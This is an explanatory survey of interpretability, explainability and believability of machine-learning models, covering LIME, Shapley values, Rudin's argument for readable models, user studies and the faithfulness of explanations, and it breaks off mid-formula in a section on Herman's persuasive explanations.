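# Interpretability, explainability and believability of machine-learning models

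## What is there to explain about a machine-learning model?

Most modern machine-learning models are too complicated to read, so people who want to understand them look for interpretability, explainability and believability. A model is interpretable to the degree that a person can follow how it turns inputs into outputs. It is explainable to the degree that someone can account for its outputs in terms a person understands, often by running a separate method after training. An explanation is believable if a particular reader finds it convincing, whether or not it is true. Researchers disagree about where interpretability ends and explainability begins.

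A machine-learning model is a function, a rule that takes an input and returns an output. A bank's credit model might take an applicant's income, debts and payment history and return an estimated chance of default. Engineers choose a general form of function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters, instead of writing the rule by hand. They then run a procedure called training, which uses thousands of past loans with known outcomes and gradually adjusts the parameters until the model's outputs match those outcomes as closely as possible. Afterwards the parameters usually stay fixed, and the bank can run the model on new applicants.

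If a model's function is a weighted sum of three inputs, a person can learn nearly everything about it by reading the three weights. A neural network is also a function, but it consists of many layers of small arithmetic units called neurons. Each neuron adds up weighted numbers from the layer before, transforms the sum and passes on the result. The largest networks have billions of parameters.

### Why the makers cannot read their own models

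Ordinary software does what it does because a programmer wrote each step. Dario Amodei, a co-founder of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, writes in *The Urgency of Interpretability* that generative AI systems, by contrast, are "grown more than they are built", a phrase he credits to his colleague Chris Olah. He writes that people who look inside such a system see vast matrices of numbers that somehow carry out the task. Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) write in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that developers design the training process but in almost all cases do not understand the mechanisms it produces.

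A machine-learning model can be opaque even to its developer, who has every parameter on disk and can repeat every multiplication. *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks* (2024) separates the opacity of inference (how a trained network gets from an input to its output) from the opacity of training, and allows that in a sense these networks are not opaque at all. People still lack a description that is short enough to hold in mind and uses terms that mean something to them.

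Going through the network neuron by neuron does not supply one. In image models, researchers found some neurons with a clear role, such as a car detector that responds when wheel detectors fire below it. In language models, Amodei reports, the vast majority of neurons were a jumble of unrelated words and concepts, apparently because this lets a network express more concepts than it has neurons. Even a tiny network can use an unexpected method. Sharkey and colleagues cite one trained to do modular addition (the arithmetic of clock faces). It used a method based on Fourier transforms, which break a signal into waves, and researchers worked this out only in retrospect.

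### What a test score leaves out

A model that works may still need explaining. Developers normally check whether a model works by holding back part of their data and counting how often the model's outputs match the known answers. Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, points out that this score requires only predictions and correct labels. If people still want an interpretation once they have the score, they presumably care about something it does not measure.

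His best example is a model that researchers trained to predict death from pneumonia. It assigned a lower risk to patients who also had asthma. Asthmatic patients in the records did die less often, because hospitals treated them more aggressively, so the pattern would have helped the model on held-back records from the same hospitals. But if doctors had used the model to decide who needed urgent care, asthmatics would have received less of the treatment that was keeping them alive.

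A classifier can also score well on a test by relying on features unrelated to its task. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a classifier to tell online newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It was right on 94% of the held-back posts, but on only 57.3% of a new collection of web pages about the two subjects, not much better than a coin toss. The classifier had relied on words unrelated to religion, such as "Posting", which appeared in 22% of the training examples, nearly always in those about atheism. A second version, trained after the researchers had removed many such words, scored lower on the test (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so anyone choosing by test score would have picked the classifier that did worse on the web pages.

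*Explaining Explanations in AI* (Mittelstadt, Russell and Wachter, 2019) lists some questions that counting a model's errors does not answer. The builder of a system wants to know whether it works as intended and complies with equality law. A person affected by its decisions is more likely to ask whether the treatment was fair, or what to do differently next time.

### Phenomenon, model, explanation, reader

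Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad image classifier on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. On 60 further pictures, it predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, regardless of the animal. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions, eight right and two wrong, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. At first, 10 students trusted the classifier. After the students saw which patches of each picture counted towards the prediction, only 3 trusted it, and the number who mentioned snow as a possible factor rose from 12 to 25.

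This example involves four things. The *phenomenon* is whatever makes an animal a wolf or a husky. The *model* is the classifier, the *explanation* is the picture showing which patches influenced the prediction, and the *reader* is the student. The model predicts the phenomenon, badly in this case, the explanation describes the model, and the reader believes or doubts the explanation.

Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, write most of this as a chain, *f* ← *h\** ← *g\**, where *f* is the true function behind the phenomenon, *h\** is the model that approximates it, and *g\** is the explanation that approximates the model. They insist on calling *g\** a model *of a model* because it is one step further from the world than *h\**. Their chain omits the reader, who has to be added at the end.

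Each relation can fail while the others hold. The snow explanation was right about the classifier but would be wrong as an account of how the animals differ. An explanation can also misdescribe a model that predicts very well, and a reader can find either kind of explanation convincing.

### The forms an explanation takes

A simple model can be its own explanation, as a set of *coefficients* or *rules*. The bank's applicant might see that each missed payment adds two points to a risk score, or that the bank refuses anyone with two missed payments and debts above half of income. These explanations need careful interpretation too. Lipton notes that the coefficient linking vaccination to flu risk may be positive or negative, depending on whether the model also includes indicators of old age, infancy or immune deficiency.

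Most of the remaining forms are *post-hoc explanations*, which a separate procedure produces after training without changing the model. One is a simpler *stand-in model*, such as a short tree of yes/no questions, that gives roughly the same outputs as the original. A stand-in can cover all cases or only cases similar to a particular one. Mittelstadt and colleagues compare stand-ins to Newtonian physics, which works well for engineers but breaks down at very large and very small scales. A reader who does not know where a stand-in stops being accurate may be worse off with it than without it.

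A *feature attribution* gives each input a number for its contribution to one output. If a model's output for a patient is "flu", the attribution might show that sneezing and headache counted towards it and the absence of fatigue counted against it. For images, the usual form is a *saliency map*, a heat map over the pixels. Software commonly computes it from the gradient, which measures how much the output would change if each pixel changed very slightly. The map holds only for that exact image, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may produce a very different map.

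*Counterfactuals* describe a change to the input that would have changed the output, such as "had your income been £4,000 higher, the bank would have approved the loan." They suit people who want to know what to do next, and they don't require the reader to learn how the model works. Another option is to show similar past cases, as a doctor refers to case studies.

*Written reasons* are explanations in ordinary sentences. Lipton describes an early system in which one model chose the moves in a game and a second model, trained on human players' commentary, described the strategy in words. Today a large language model (a network that generates text) can write the reasons for its own answers. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) treats these self-explanations as a kind of stand-in model, which ought to help an observer predict how the language model will answer similar questions.

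Finally, there are accounts of *internal circuits*, which trace a computation through the network's own parts. They come from mechanistic interpretability, the branch of research that tries to reverse-engineer networks. In Amodei's example, a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. A pattern of activity for "Dallas" sets off one for "Texas", which together with "capital" sets off "Austin". Amodei wrote in 2025 that researchers had found only a small number of circuits and expected a model to contain millions. A review from later that year, *Unboxing the Black Box*, describes the research as still confined to toy models or small fragments of larger networks. Some researchers distinguish circuit accounts from post-hoc methods, but Oh and Jin put both in the same position in the chain, because circuit accounts are more detailed but still describe the network.

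### LIME: a stand-in for one prediction

Ribeiro and colleagues introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) alongside the newsgroup and husky experiments. It needs only to send inputs to the model and read the outputs, without looking inside. Suppose a user wants to know why the newsgroup classifier labelled one post "atheism".

1. LIME rewrites the post as a list of words, each present (1) or absent (0). For a photograph the units are patches of similar pixels.
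2. It makes thousands of altered copies by deleting words at random, few from some copies and many from others.
3. It runs every copy through the classifier and records the resulting probability of "atheism".
4. It gives each copy a weight according to its closeness to the original post. The weight is exp(−*D*²/*σ*²), where *D* is the distance between copy and original and *σ* sets how fast the weight falls off. A copy that lacks two words counts for a lot, and one that lacks nearly all of them counts for little.
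5. It fits a linear model to the weighted copies, keeping only a handful of words, say six or ten, and finding the coefficient for each that best reproduces the recorded probabilities.

The user sees a few words with their coefficients. For the newsgroup classifier, these included "Posting", "Host" and "Re", and even a user who knows nothing about machine learning can see that something has gone wrong.

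LIME looks for the stand-in *g* that minimises *L*(*f*, *g*, *π*) + Ω(*g*), where *f* is the classifier, not the phenomenon. *L* measures how far the stand-in's outputs are from the classifier's, using the closeness weights *π*, and Ω penalises complexity. Minimising the sum is a compromise, because a longer list of words could match the classifier better but fewer people could follow it.

The method cannot explain some behaviour. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no selection of patches will show why, because the tone is everywhere. The deletions are also random, so two runs on the same post can return different coefficients. Ribeiro and colleagues considered LIME fairly robust to this noise. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) disagrees, and argues that users should not overlook the sampling around an input as a source of uncertainty.

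### Shapley values: sharing out a prediction

Shapley values come from game theory, where they are used to divide a team's winnings fairly among players who contributed unequally. *Generating Counterfactual and Contrastive Explanations using SHAP* (2019) treats each feature as a player and the prediction as the payout. The amount to divide is the difference between the prediction being explained and the average prediction. Features join one at a time, each is credited with the change it brings, and each feature's credit is averaged over all possible orders.

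Take an invented applicant with a low income and high debts, and a credit model with only those two inputs.

| Features supplied to the model | Estimated chance of default |
|---|---|
| Neither (the average over all applicants) | 20% |
| Low income only | 30% |
| High debts only | 25% |
| Both | 50% |

If income joins first, it adds 10 points (from 20 to 30) and debts then add 20 (from 30 to 50). If debts join first, they add 5 and income then adds 25. The average for income is (10 + 25) / 2 = 17.5 points, and for debts (20 + 5) / 2 = 12.5. These averages add up to 30 points, the difference between the average of 20% and this applicant's 50%.

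With *M* features the same calculation reads

*φᵢ* = Σ [ |*S*|! (*M* − |*S*| − 1)! / *M*! ] × [ *v*(*S* with *i*) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of features that leaves out feature *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly the features in *S* come before *i*. With two features it is always one half.

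In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) built the SHAP method on this formula. They proved that, once you choose how to represent a missing feature, only one way of assigning additive contributions has three properties. The contributions sum to the output, and a missing feature gets zero. If the model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much in every combination as before, the contribution assigned to it does not fall. LIME's usual settings do not guarantee all three properties, but Lundberg and Lee also found weights that make LIME's regression return Shapley values.

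In practice the numbers are estimates. Thirty features give more than a billion sets, so software samples them. Most models also cannot run with an input missing, so the software fills the gap with values from other cases, often assuming that the features are independent.

Even an exact Shapley value is easy to misread. Mittelstadt and colleagues point out that features can depend on each other, which is a general problem with giving each feature a single number. The applicant above might think that the estimate would be 17.5 points lower without the low income. But with the debts as they are, replacing the low income by an average over all applicants would lower the estimate from 50% to 25%, a drop of 25 points.

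## How do interpretability and explainability differ?

Whether methods such as LIME and SHAP make a model interpretable depends on the definition of interpretability. Lipton counts their output as one kind of interpretability. Other computer scientists call a model interpretable only if people can understand it without such methods. Some physicists would say that a Shapley value helps to interpret a model but explains something only once a scientist has connected it to known physics. Many authors use "interpretability" and "explainability" as synonyms.

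### No agreed usage

In 2017 a House of Lords review of AI noted that its expert witnesses' terminology varied widely, and that some used "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeably. *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (Madsen, Lakkaraju and colleagues, 2024) cites the review and adopts a common definition that combines the two ideas, describing interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". Under this definition, a model is interpretable if someone can explain it. *Survey of Explainable Machine Learning with Visual and Granular Methods beyond Quasi-explanations* (Kovalerchuk, Ahmad and Teredesai, 2020) quotes the researcher Tim Miller, who also uses both words for how well a person could understand a decision, and reserves "explanation" for the act of explaining it.

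According to *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (Leblanc, 2023), authors often write "interpretability" when they mean methods for explaining a black box (a model whose workings people can't follow), but they don't write "explainability" when they mean interpretability.

### Lipton's three kinds of transparency

Lipton divides interpretability into transparency, which concerns how a model works, and post-hoc interpretation, which covers other useful information people can get from it. He considers transparency at the level of the whole model, its individual components, and its training algorithm.

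*Simulatability* means that a person can take the whole model's inputs and parameters and work through every calculation in a reasonable time. A credit model with three weights easily meets this standard. Decision trees are less clear-cut, because a tree may be too large to read as a whole even though any one applicant's path through it takes only a few steps.

A model has *decomposability* if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning. For example, one branch of a decision tree might hold all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. A model with anonymous or heavily processed inputs is not decomposable, even if it is small.

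*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Training a linear model provably leads to a single solution, even on data nobody has seen yet, but there is no such guarantee for deep neural networks.

A linear model with ten thousand inputs has algorithmic transparency but not simulatability. Lipton adds that humans have none of his three kinds of transparency. When people explain their decisions, they offer post-hoc interpretations, and the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

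### Authors who keep the words apart

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, distinguishes understanding a model directly from describing it from outside. An interpretable model has a form restricted to make it useful to someone or consistent with what people know about the subject. A bank might require, for instance, that the estimated risk never falls as debts rise. Explainable machine learning, in her usage, means building a second model to explain a black box, which is a model that is too complicated for anyone to understand or that its owner keeps secret. Leblanc follows her and measures interpretability by how well a given person can understand a model's decisions from the model alone.

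*Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), bases the distinction on experimental psychology. In this account, an explanation describes the mechanism that led to an output. An interpretation is what the output means to a person who has to make a decision. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation is that the car's program detected irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should visit a mechanic. Broniatowski argues that people differ in how much detail they want and can use, so designers should give different users different output.

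*Interpreting "Interpretability" and Explaining "Explainability" in Machine Learning in Physics* (Gambhir, Lucie-Smith and Thaler, 2026) ties interpretability to a model's structure and explainability to its scientific content. Interpreting a model means understanding, at least approximately, how it gets from inputs to outputs, and explaining it means connecting that understanding to what scientists already know about the subject. Newton's law of gravity would be just as interpretable with a different gravitational constant, because its form would be the same.

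Earth scientists had proposed something similar. Tuia, Roscher and colleagues (2021) say in *Towards a Collective Agenda on AI for Earth Science Data Analysis* that an explanation combines an interpretation with domain knowledge, so two specialists can start from the same interpretation and reach different explanations. Kovalerchuk and colleagues make nearly the same distinction in different words. They call a model *explainable* if an expert understands it and can apply it to new cases, and *explained* only if the expert also accepts it based on knowledge from outside the dataset.

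| Author | Interpretability | Explainability | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipton | Transparency of the model, its parts or its training, or a useful post-hoc account | No separate definition; explanations are one route to interpretability | A short decision tree is transparent; a heat map gives a post-hoc interpretation of a network |
| Rudin | The model has a form that people can use directly or that respects knowledge of the subject | A second model accounts for a black box | A short list of if-then rules, against a linear stand-in for a secret risk score |
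| Broniatowski | What an output means for the user's purpose | The mechanism that produced the output | "See a mechanic", against "the program detected irregular fuel flow" |
| Gambhir and colleagues | How well people understand or can approximate the model's workings | How well they can connect those workings to domain knowledge | Seeing that a formula is a power law, against recognising it as gravity |
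| Tuia and colleagues | Presenting the model's processes in terms people understand | Combining that with domain knowledge | A heat map over a satellite image, against a scientist's account of why those areas matter |
| Kovalerchuk and colleagues | An expert understands what the model says | Much the same; they add *explained* for a model the expert also accepts | An accurate medical rule that no doctor can yet account for is explainable but not explained |
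| Madsen and colleagues | The ability to explain a model in terms people understand | The same thing | A decision tree and a heat map both count |

### Do NIST and the physicists use the words in opposite senses?

Broniatowski calls a description of how a program got from its inputs to its output an explanation, and an account of what the output means, based on outside knowledge, an interpretation. Gambhir and colleagues mostly use the two terms the other way around.

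The swap is not exact, though. For Broniatowski, the outside knowledge includes the user's goals and values, while the physicists consider only science. The advice "see a mechanic" fits neither of the physicists' definitions. They also hold that interpretation must come before explanation, but Broniatowski thinks people form both at once, and his driver can interpret the warning light without any explanation of it.

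One of Broniatowski's own examples doesn't fit this pattern. A meteorologist looks at the coefficients of a rainfall model and recognises the signs of a cold front. Broniatowski groups this with explanation because the meteorologist is examining how the model reached its forecast. The physicists would also call it explanation, but because she has connected the coefficients to known weather. Anyone comparing the two literatures therefore has to check what each author is describing and can't just swap the terms.

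### Can a model be explainable without being interpretable?

Gambhir and colleagues go through the four possible combinations. Newtonian gravity is both interpretable and explainable, and so are many small decision trees.

Models that are interpretable but not explainable are fairly common. Researchers can see which visual patterns activate one layer of an image network but be unable to relate those patterns to any physics. Models that people wrote by hand can have the same problem. For example, cosmologists describe the density of dark matter halos (the invisible clumps of matter around galaxies) with simple formulas fitted to simulations. They know how each parameter changes the curve, but not why the curve has that shape.

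Proprietary language models are neither interpretable nor explainable, since the user can't inspect them. The physicists think such models serve better as assistants to scientists than as scientific models.

They write that explainable but uninterpretable models generally do not exist, because one has to identify some component or behaviour of a model before relating it to domain knowledge.

As stated, the claim is true by definition, because Gambhir and colleagues define explainability as the ability to map "our interpretation of a model" onto existing knowledge. How informative it is depends on how little interpretation is enough, and their examples suggest that very little is. One is a calculation in quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the strong nuclear force, carried to ten rounds of correction. The integrals are close to impossible, but a physicist can still see how the answer scales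 with the strength of the force. Another is a neural network that imitates a slow simulation. Nobody can follow its internal workings, but users can feed it noisy or extreme inputs and check where it stops behaving sensibly. Gambhir and colleagues count this as partial interpretation. Anyone who can run a model can test it this way, so by this standard hardly any black box is wholly uninterpretable.

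Their treatment of AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, shows the same difficulty. They list it as neither interpretable nor explainable, but in a footnote they use biology to explain its predictions. Parts of a protein that sit close together tend to have correlated histories of mutation, and AlphaFold's design uses this correlation. They add that nobody could have given this explanation without interpreting AlphaFold's structure. In that case AlphaFold is partly interpretable and partly explainable, and the four categories are regions on two continuous scales, one for interpretability and one for explainability.

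So the claim holds if "partly interpretable" includes knowing how a model behaves when tested. It fails if the phrase means that a person can follow the computation, as in Lipton's simulatability, because the physicists' own imitation of a simulation would then be a counterexample. The physicists also write that for a precise measurement of the strong force's strength "explainability is crucial, while interpretability is not", which makes sense only if a model can have much more of one than of the other.

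### Rudin's case for readable models

Rudin wants people who make decisions about parole, medical treatment or credit to use models they can understand instead of attaching explanations to black boxes. Such an explanation is a stand-in model that imitates the black box. Rudin argues that if the stand-in matched the black box completely, the black box would be unnecessary, so an explanation that accompanies a black box must be wrong about it somewhere. If the stand-in agrees with the black box in 90% of cases, it is wrong in the other 10%, and Rudin concludes that the user can trust neither model.

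That conclusion is hasty. The user can run both models on any particular case and see whether they agree, and a good test record is some reason to trust a black box even if the explanation is poor.

Rudin's better argument is that two models can make the same predictions in different ways. COMPAS is a commercial score that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to estimate the risk that someone will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica approximated it with a linear model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depended on race even after allowing for age and criminal history. Rudin answers that COMPAS may depend on race only through its correlation with those two factors. A rule such as "high risk because this person is black" could then reproduce many of the scores and still misdescribe how COMPAS calculates them. She would call such rules "summaries of predictions" instead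 of explanations.

An explanation can also leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two saliency maps for one photograph of a dog, and the evidence for "Siberian husky" looks essentially the same as the evidence for "transverse flute". Such maps show which parts of the image affect the network's output, but not how the network uses them. Researchers who publish only the map for the correct label hide this problem.

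Other objections are practical. COMPAS needs more than 130 pieces of information, which people type in by hand. Rudin calculates that if they get 1% of entries wrong, more than half of all forms will contain at least one mistake. (If the mistakes are independent, the figure is about 73%.) COMPAS also ignores the seriousness of the current crime, which judges are supposed to consider separately. Some judges may not know this, but they could see it in a readable model.

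Rudin calls the usual defence of black boxes, that they are more accurate, a myth for data with meaningful columns, such as age or number of past offences. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electricity grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. The team gained much more by reading the results, finding mistakes in the data and trying again.

Her main exhibit is a model that an algorithm called CORELS learned from records in Broward County, Florida. This is all of it:

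1. If the person is a man aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
2. Otherwise, if the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
3. Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
4. Otherwise, predict no arrest.

CORELS searches for the list that minimises

(share of training cases the list gets wrong) + *λ* × (number of rules)

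where *λ* is the price of an extra rule. If *λ* is 0.01, the algorithm adds a rule only if it cuts the error rate by at least one percentage point. There are far too many possible lists to try one by one, but the designers proved theorems that exclude most of them, and the program found the best list for Broward County in under a minute. On these records it has similar rates of correct and false alarms to COMPAS.

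The comparison weakens the case for COMPAS, but it is little evidence about neural networks, because experts designed COMPAS by hand and Rudin thinks people could understand it if the company published it. She has broader evidence on predicting rearrest, since complicated and simple learning methods seem to do it about equally well. For images, she claims only that designers can build in some forms of interpretability without losing accuracy.

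Gambhir and colleagues see a trade-off between interpretability and *expressivity*, the range of functions a model can represent. This is compatible with Rudin's view, because although a short rule list can represent very few functions, that reduces accuracy only when the phenomenon needs one it can't represent. Rearrest records apparently don't need such a function, but human language, which Gambhir and colleagues give as an example of something both complex and poorly understood, probably does.

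Rudin admits that interpretable models take more computing, subject knowledge and analytical skill to build, and that companies earn less from a model anyone can copy. She argues that for serious decisions the extra work costs less than a flawed model. One of her proposals would require any organisation that introduces a black box to report how accurate the interpretable alternatives are.

### Replies to Rudin

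Two years earlier, Lipton had argued that no family of models is readable by nature. A linear model with a huge number of inputs, an unwieldy rule list or a very deep tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network. Linear models also often need heavily engineered inputs, which people may not understand, to match a network's accuracy. This is a good objection to calling every tree or linear model interpretable, but it is weaker against Rudin, who asks for short models and cites the estimate that people can handle about seven items at once.

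Kovalerchuk and colleagues question whether even short linear models are interpretable when their inputs have different units. If a model gives length a weight of 0.5 per decimetre and mass a weight of 2 per kilogram, mass seems to matter more. Measuring length in metres instead changes its weight to 5, so length seems to matter more, although the predictions stay the same. They suggest replacing the linear formula with many small if-then rules in ordinary units, and showing the user only the rule that applies to the case at hand.

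Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg objected in 2020 that calling a model "inherently interpretable" is a claim its designers still have to prove. Madsen and colleagues add that often only part of a model is readable. Some networks, for example, answer questions about a text by chaining modules with names like "find", "filter" and "find-max-num". Anyone can read the chain, but each module is a black box, with little guarantee that it does what its name suggests. Researchers have had a similar dispute over attention weights, the numbers some language models use to combine information from different words. The objection applies to the partly readable neural networks that Rudin also hopes for, but not to the Broward County list, whose rules are the whole model.

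Madsen and colleagues also doubt that most companies have the choice Rudin offers. Few employ people who can design a custom interpretable model, so in practice they choose between a basic decision tree and a ready-made neural network, and only the neural network is competitive.

Leblanc thinks readable models and explanations each make up for weaknesses in the other, so it is a mistake to treat them as substitutes. A readable model leaves many questions open. The statistician Francis Anscombe constructed four small datasets that look very different on a graph but produce almost the same regression line, so someone who sees only the line can't tell which data it came from. A model also doesn't list the training cases that influenced it most, or the smallest change that would reverse a decision. Reading a model won't prove that it is fair either, because a model that leaves out race or sex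 can still reflect them indirectly through other variables, and detecting this usually takes statistics.

Users can check explanations of black boxes only against other explanations, and software shortcuts make this weakness worse. TreeSHAP, a fast way of estimating Shapley values for tree-based models, can assign importance to an input that doesn't affect the output.

With a readable model, people can check an explanation against the model itself. For example, the Broward County list predicts that police will arrest a 20-year-old man with no prior offences. A counterfactual explanation might be that the list would predict no arrest if he were 21. Anyone can confirm this from the rules in a few seconds. But the rules give no reason why the prediction should change at 21, and a criminologist might reject the cut-off as an accident of the data. In the vocabulary of Kovalerchuk and colleagues,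 the list is explainable but not yet explained. Whether age has any causal effect on rearrest is a separate question.

### Do people understand a transparent model better and catch its mistakes?

Most of this debate rests on intuitions about what people can follow. Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, argue that researchers should measure what people can follow. A designer can't adjust interpretability directly, but can change the number of inputs or display the coefficients, and then see how users' behavior changes. They registered their hypotheses in advance and ran four experiments, in which a total of 3,800 participants estimated New York apartment prices with the help of a linear regression model.

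For the first experiment, the researchers recruited 1,250 people in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, and randomly assigned them to five groups. Four groups had a model, which used either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight, and either showed its coefficients or hid them as a black box. The fifth group had no model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment. The two-input and eight-input models gave the same rounded predictions for ordinary apartments, so for those apartments the four groups with a model differed only in how the researchers presented it.

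Participants practised on ten apartments and learned the real prices. They then saw twelve new ones. For each, participants with a model guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and gave their own estimate of the price.

The group that saw the coefficients of the two-input model guessed its predictions better than the other groups did (*p* < 0.001). Lipton calls this property simulatability, and the result supports Rudin's preference for short models. But these participants followed the model no more closely than people with the eight-input black box did (*p* = 0.5). Following it more closely would have helped them, because the model was more accurate than its users on ordinary apartments.

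The last two apartments tested whether participants would catch a mistake. The model added $350,000 for every bathroom, so it far overpriced an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the coefficients, including the $350,000, corrected this error less than people with a black box (*p* = 0.003). On a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the two groups did not differ significantly in how far they departed from the model (*p* = 0.379), and people with no model priced the apartment most accurately.

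A second experiment, with 750 new participants and apartment prices cut to a tenth, gave much the same results. In both experiments, people using the eight-input model with visible coefficients were the worst at guessing its predictions. On ordinary apartments, they also strayed furthest from those predictions and made the largest pricing errors. The researchers noticed this pattern only afterwards, so it is weaker evidence than the results of the tests they had planned.

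The researchers suspected that the display gave people too much to take in. In the third experiment, 1,000 new participants priced all twelve apartments before hearing about any model, and revised their estimates later. The researchers measured how far each person moved towards the model's prediction. Someone who first says $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway and scores 0.5. Showing people a simple, transparent model made no meaningful difference to this score. But people who saw coefficients were better at correcting the model's mistakes than in the earlier experiments, perhaps because they had already noticed the odd apartments themselves. In the fourth experiment, some participants saw a note pointing out that an apartment was unusual. The disadvantage of seeing the coefficients essentially disappeared among these participants.

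These participants were lay people who were paid a flat fee in the first two experiments, and the finding about mistakes rests on very few apartments. The husky experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues had the opposite result, since most of the students who had trusted the bad classifier stopped trusting it after seeing its explanations. But those students had studied machine learning, and the researchers had asked them to judge the classifier. Rudin's team in New York was also looking for faults when it read its models. The apartment participants were estimating prices, and until the fourth experiment nobody told them that anything might be unusual.

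## When is an explanation believable, accurate or valid?

An explanation is *believable* if it convinces a particular reader, whether or not it is accurate or valid. It is *accurate* if it correctly describes what the model did to reach its output. Researchers usually call this property faithfulness, and it is separate from how often the model's predictions are right. In the apartment experiments, for example, participants who saw the model's coefficients had an exact account of the model but a poor guide to the price of an unusual apartment. An explanation is *valid* if what readers take it to mean about the world is true, for instance that a certain shadow on an X-ray is a sign of disease. Oh and Jin argue that an explanation can be invalid even if it is perfectly accurate and the model predicts well.

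### An invented X-ray classifier

Suppose a hospital has a classifier that estimates the probability of pneumonia from a chest X-ray. It uses only two facts about the film. *M* is 1 if the film carries a mark from a portable scanner and 0 if it doesn't. *O* is 1 if the lung shows an opacity (a pale patch where there should be air) and 0 if it doesn't. The classifier calculates

log-odds of pneumonia = −2 + 4*M* + 0.5*O*

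and turns the result into a probability with the formula 1 / (1 + exp(−log-odds)). Only four outputs are possible.

| Film | Log-odds | Probability of pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| No mark, no opacity | −2 | 0.119 |
| Opacity only | −1.5 | 0.182 |
| Mark only | 2 | 0.881 |
| Mark and opacity | 2.5 | 0.924 |

A doctor asks why a film with both an opacity and a scanner mark scored 0.924. "Because of the opacity" is believable and medically sound, since an opacity is a real sign of pneumonia. But it is inaccurate, because the classifier would have returned 0.881 for the same film with a clear lung. "Because of the scanner mark" is accurate, since the probability would drop to 0.182 without the mark, but it seems absurd to the doctor because the mark isn't part of the patient.

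A classifier could learn a rule like this if the hospital used portable scanners mostly for its sickest patients. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (2018) reported a similar case. Neural networks could tell portable X-rays taken on one hospital's wards from those taken in its emergency department with 100% accuracy, and the two groups of patients had significantly different rates of pneumonia. The emergency department's X-rays had inverted colours and text indicating a portable scanner, which the researchers noticed only after looking through the images themselves. A pneumonia model could have used this text, but these findings don't prove that one did.

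Whether an explanation is believable depends on the reader. A radiographer who knows which patients get portable scans might accept "because of the scanner mark", while the doctor rejects it. The explanation's accuracy doesn't depend on the reader, because removing the mark lowers the model's estimate by 74 percentage points in either case.

### Every combination is possible

In the table below, the reader takes "because of X" to mean, among other things, that X is actually relevant to the illness. The explanation is valid if X is relevant. Each example concerns the film with both the mark and the opacity, unless it mentions another model.

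| Believed | Accurate | Valid | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A doctor reads that the opacity raised the estimate slightly, from 0.881 to 0.924. |
| Yes | Yes | No | Another model lowers a patient's estimated risk because she takes vitamin pills. She concludes that the pills protect her, but they are only a sign that she looks after her health. |
| Yes | No | Yes | A doctor reads "because of the opacity". |
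| Yes | No | No | A patient's uncle reads "because he went out with wet hair", which the classifier has no record of. |
| No | Yes | Yes | Another classifier relies on a real early sign of pneumonia that the doctor has never heard of. |
| No | Yes | No | A doctor reads "because of the scanner mark". |
| No | No | Yes | A doctor reads "because of the patient's fever", but knows that the classifier receives only the film. |
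| No | No | No | A doctor reads "because it is Tuesday". |

Some of these entries would change if the reader drew a different conclusion. For example, the explanation "because of the scanner mark" might well be valid if the doctor took it to mean only that patients with portable scans have pneumonia more often at this hospital.

### Herman's descriptive and persuasive explanations

Herman (2017) drew an early version of the distinction between accuracy and believability in *The Promise and Peril of Human Evaluation for Model Interpretability*. Herman calls a strategy for producing explanations *descriptive* if it matches the model as closely as the chosen form of explanation allows, and *persuasive* if it gives up some of that closeness to suit the user's preferences, knowledge or way of thinking.

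Persuasion in this sense can be harmless. Suppose a 40-level decision tree describes a model well but is too large for anyone to take in, so a researcher removes everything below the tenth level. Herman counts the cut as persuasive because it makes the tree easier to accept and understand but less accurate. The boundary between persuasive and descriptive explanations isn't sharp, since Herman also allows "trees with fewer than ten levels" as a form of explanation, and the most accurate tree of that form would be descriptive. Herman suggests producing the descriptive explanation first and altering it for the user in a separate step. Researchers can then measure the accuracy of the first version without asking users.

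Herman worries mainly about methods that researchers judge by users' reactions. People tend to understand and trust models that match their expectations. If those expectations are wrong, a method can score better by producing explanations that match them. Researchers then publish and imitate the methods with the best scores, so the bias can spread through the field without anyone intending it.

One of Herman's proposals is to put the user's expectations into the formula openly, where researchers can control their influence. The extra term is

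*C* × Σ (what the user expects − what the explanation predicts)²

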